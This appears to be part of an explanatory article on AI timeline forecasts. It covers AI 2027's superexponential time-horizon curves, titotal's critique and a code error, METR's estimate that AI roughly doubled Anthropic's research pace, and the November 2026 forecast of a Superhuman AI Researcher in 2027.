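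The table shows how many months it takes to get from 15 minutes to each threshold.

| Each doubling is shorter by | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Tasks of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 65 | Never |
| 5% | 32 | 45 | 80 |
| 10% | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| 15% | 21 | 25 | 27 |

On an exponential, choosing Lifland's threshold instead of Jurkovic's delays the date by 25 months. On the 10% curve, the delay is only seven months because the later doublings are so quick. The date on that curve depends more on the 10% figure. Changing it to 5% moves the end date to November 2031, and changing it to 15% moves it to mid-2027. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the figure by judgement because METR had measured too few models for them to estimate it.

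There are two reasons to expect a curve of this kind. For a person, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, because someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month can usually keep going. Also, if AI ever learns to do projects of any length, its horizon will have become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible under exponential growth. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that AI might not follow the human pattern, since it had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

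The 10% curve with a 4-month first doubling gives an 80% horizon of about 24 hours in November 2026, while steady 4-month doublings give 8 hours. METR's November results suggest roughly five hours for the best model. This favours steady doublings so far, although METR had switched to harder tasks, and a curve that steepens later would also fit.

### Adding AI's own research

The other source of speed is a multiplier that measures how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would raise it to 8.5, while Jurkovic thought 5.5. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so a multiplier of 8.5 would make overall AI progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, times as fast.

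Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each step of progress doubles the speed of research and the first step takes 12 months.

| Work in each step, compared with the last | Length of successive steps (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinitely many steps in 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Infinitely many steps in 48 months |
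| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady progress |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

The first two rows are the same series as the shrinking doublings, with *r* equal to 0.5 and 0.75. In the last row, progress slows even though AI doubles the speed of research at every step.

In May 2025 Lifland changed how the forecast handled these diminishing returns. That change alone made the simpler method's median 13 months later. Together with several smaller changes, it moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other method's median from December 2028 to March 2030.

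### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the writer titotal, after examining the forecast and its code in detail, argued that AI 2027 had assumed the shape of its curve instead of finding it in the data. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite within a few years almost regardless of where AI starts. titotal set out six stories about AI progress that all fitted the existing data but led to very different futures.

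titotal also asked what the end of the curve would mean in practice. Just before the horizon becomes infinite, it grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. An AI that mostly failed at the longer tasks would succeed at most of them five weeks later, with hardly any new chips, data or staff. AI's own research couldn't explain the improvement, because the authors had counted that separately.

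Another objection was that the forecast, run backwards, implied that AI progress used to be much slower than it really was. A commenter suggested splitting progress into a human part that stays constant and an AI part that grows exponentially. The forecasters had meant to do this, but in December 2025 they disclosed an error in their code. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the human part is 1 and the AI part goes from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the AI part should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code applied the formula to the whole multiplier and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The error shifted the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by about nine months.

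Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They admitted that a graph they had shared online did not show a typical run of their simulation, and they dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on the gap between public and internal models. Lifland agreed that the forecast's many adjustable inputs were a reason to distrust it, and that he had probably tuned some of them unintentionally to fit his existing beliefs. But he said the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's minds. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better forecast.

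titotal was right about the curve. But a steady exponential is also an assumption once it goes beyond the data, so the critique supports a wider range of dates more than it supports a later one. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. As one reader replied, such plans have to include the possibility of very fast progress.

### The authors' forecasts get longer, then shorter

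The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old forecast, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

They also changed the milestone to an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

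| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. At 65%, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They estimated that AI's boost to research was much further behind, at only 17% of what they had predicted for that point.

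By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in the time horizon as a basis for the forecast. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about the superexponential curve. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, measured as the speed-up minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, successive doublings of the extra 0.5 make them 2, 3, 5 and 9 times as fast. This measure is much closer to what they want to forecast, but it depends on engineers' ability to judge their own speed.

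### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without payment, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability scale. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows scores rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

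When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Assessments of the pace also depend on whether they include internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump.

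METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more at the start. Later forecasts depend heavily on that guess. An acceleration of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.3 for all developers, whose acceleration was 1.4.

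Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, the information a forecaster would need most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company published a document in August saying that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and a private version gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In its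 amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

### The November 2026 forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecasts much earlier. Their main milestone was now a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is harder to achieve than a superhuman coder, because it includes deciding what to study. All the authors expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

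They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI-driven speed-up was 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the original scenario on this measure.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
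| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much research speed each point of capability adds | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these are simple extrapolations that leave out further acceleration, so not all of the early dates depend on explosive growth. But the methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on data from Anthropic.

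The earliest date, February 2027, is the least convincing. Before METR's report, the authors' most aggressive simulation had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. To get the new date, they used only the simulated futures that reached that speed-up. This is a standard way to use new evidence if the simulation is basically sound, but the evidence suggested that this one was not, and the authors could not work out what was wrong with it. They also found that requiring simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later.

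Other forecasters were surprised too. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. Mowshowitz reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For it to compound, AI has to speed up research faster than the research gets harder, which is the same condition as in the table of research steps.

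### Computing power, experiments and judgement

AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still need thousands of chips for a week. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this in 2025 by guessing that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve only 15% faster once computing power became the bottleneck.

Kwa cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, yet METR estimates the overall acceleration at only about twofold. Suppose coding used to take half of a research project's time and is now eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of its old time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed, so any further gain would require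 AI to speed up the rest of the work.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so the match with METR's figure is partly luck. *AI 2027* also addresses the bottleneck, arguing that better researchers choose better experiments and get more out of the same chips. If half of AI progress comes from algorithms, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would make overall progress five times as fast even if computing power stopped growing.

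That answer depends on judgement about what to try, and AI has been weaker at that. METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other forecasters cannot tell how hard METR looked or how close any limit might be.

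METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) makes more cautious assumptions, leaving out both the complete automation of coding and the superhuman research judgement that drive the AI Futures Project's fastest forecasts. It extends the growth in computing power and algorithmic progress at the rates of the time, and still reaches more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. Leaving out the most speculative assumptions therefore makes the forecast about five years later than the November one. The model still includes the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, and the note came out before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

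### Whether people set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Prospect contrasts with the forecasts of Kokotajlo and other "AI prophets".

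The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies less to AI companies. Their engineers are among the keenest users of AI, and they can start using a new model before its public release. The feedback loop in *AI 2027* needs only a few such companies to automate their own work, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not stop it directly. Slow adoption could still delay the loop by reducing the revenue that developers need to pay for chips. By the later part of 2026, though, the leading companies' revenue was higher than the scenario had predicted.

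The argument is much stronger for transformative AI. A research system in a data centre does not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did until people build, buy or permit what it invents. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not refute Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan if the wider economy then took decades to change.
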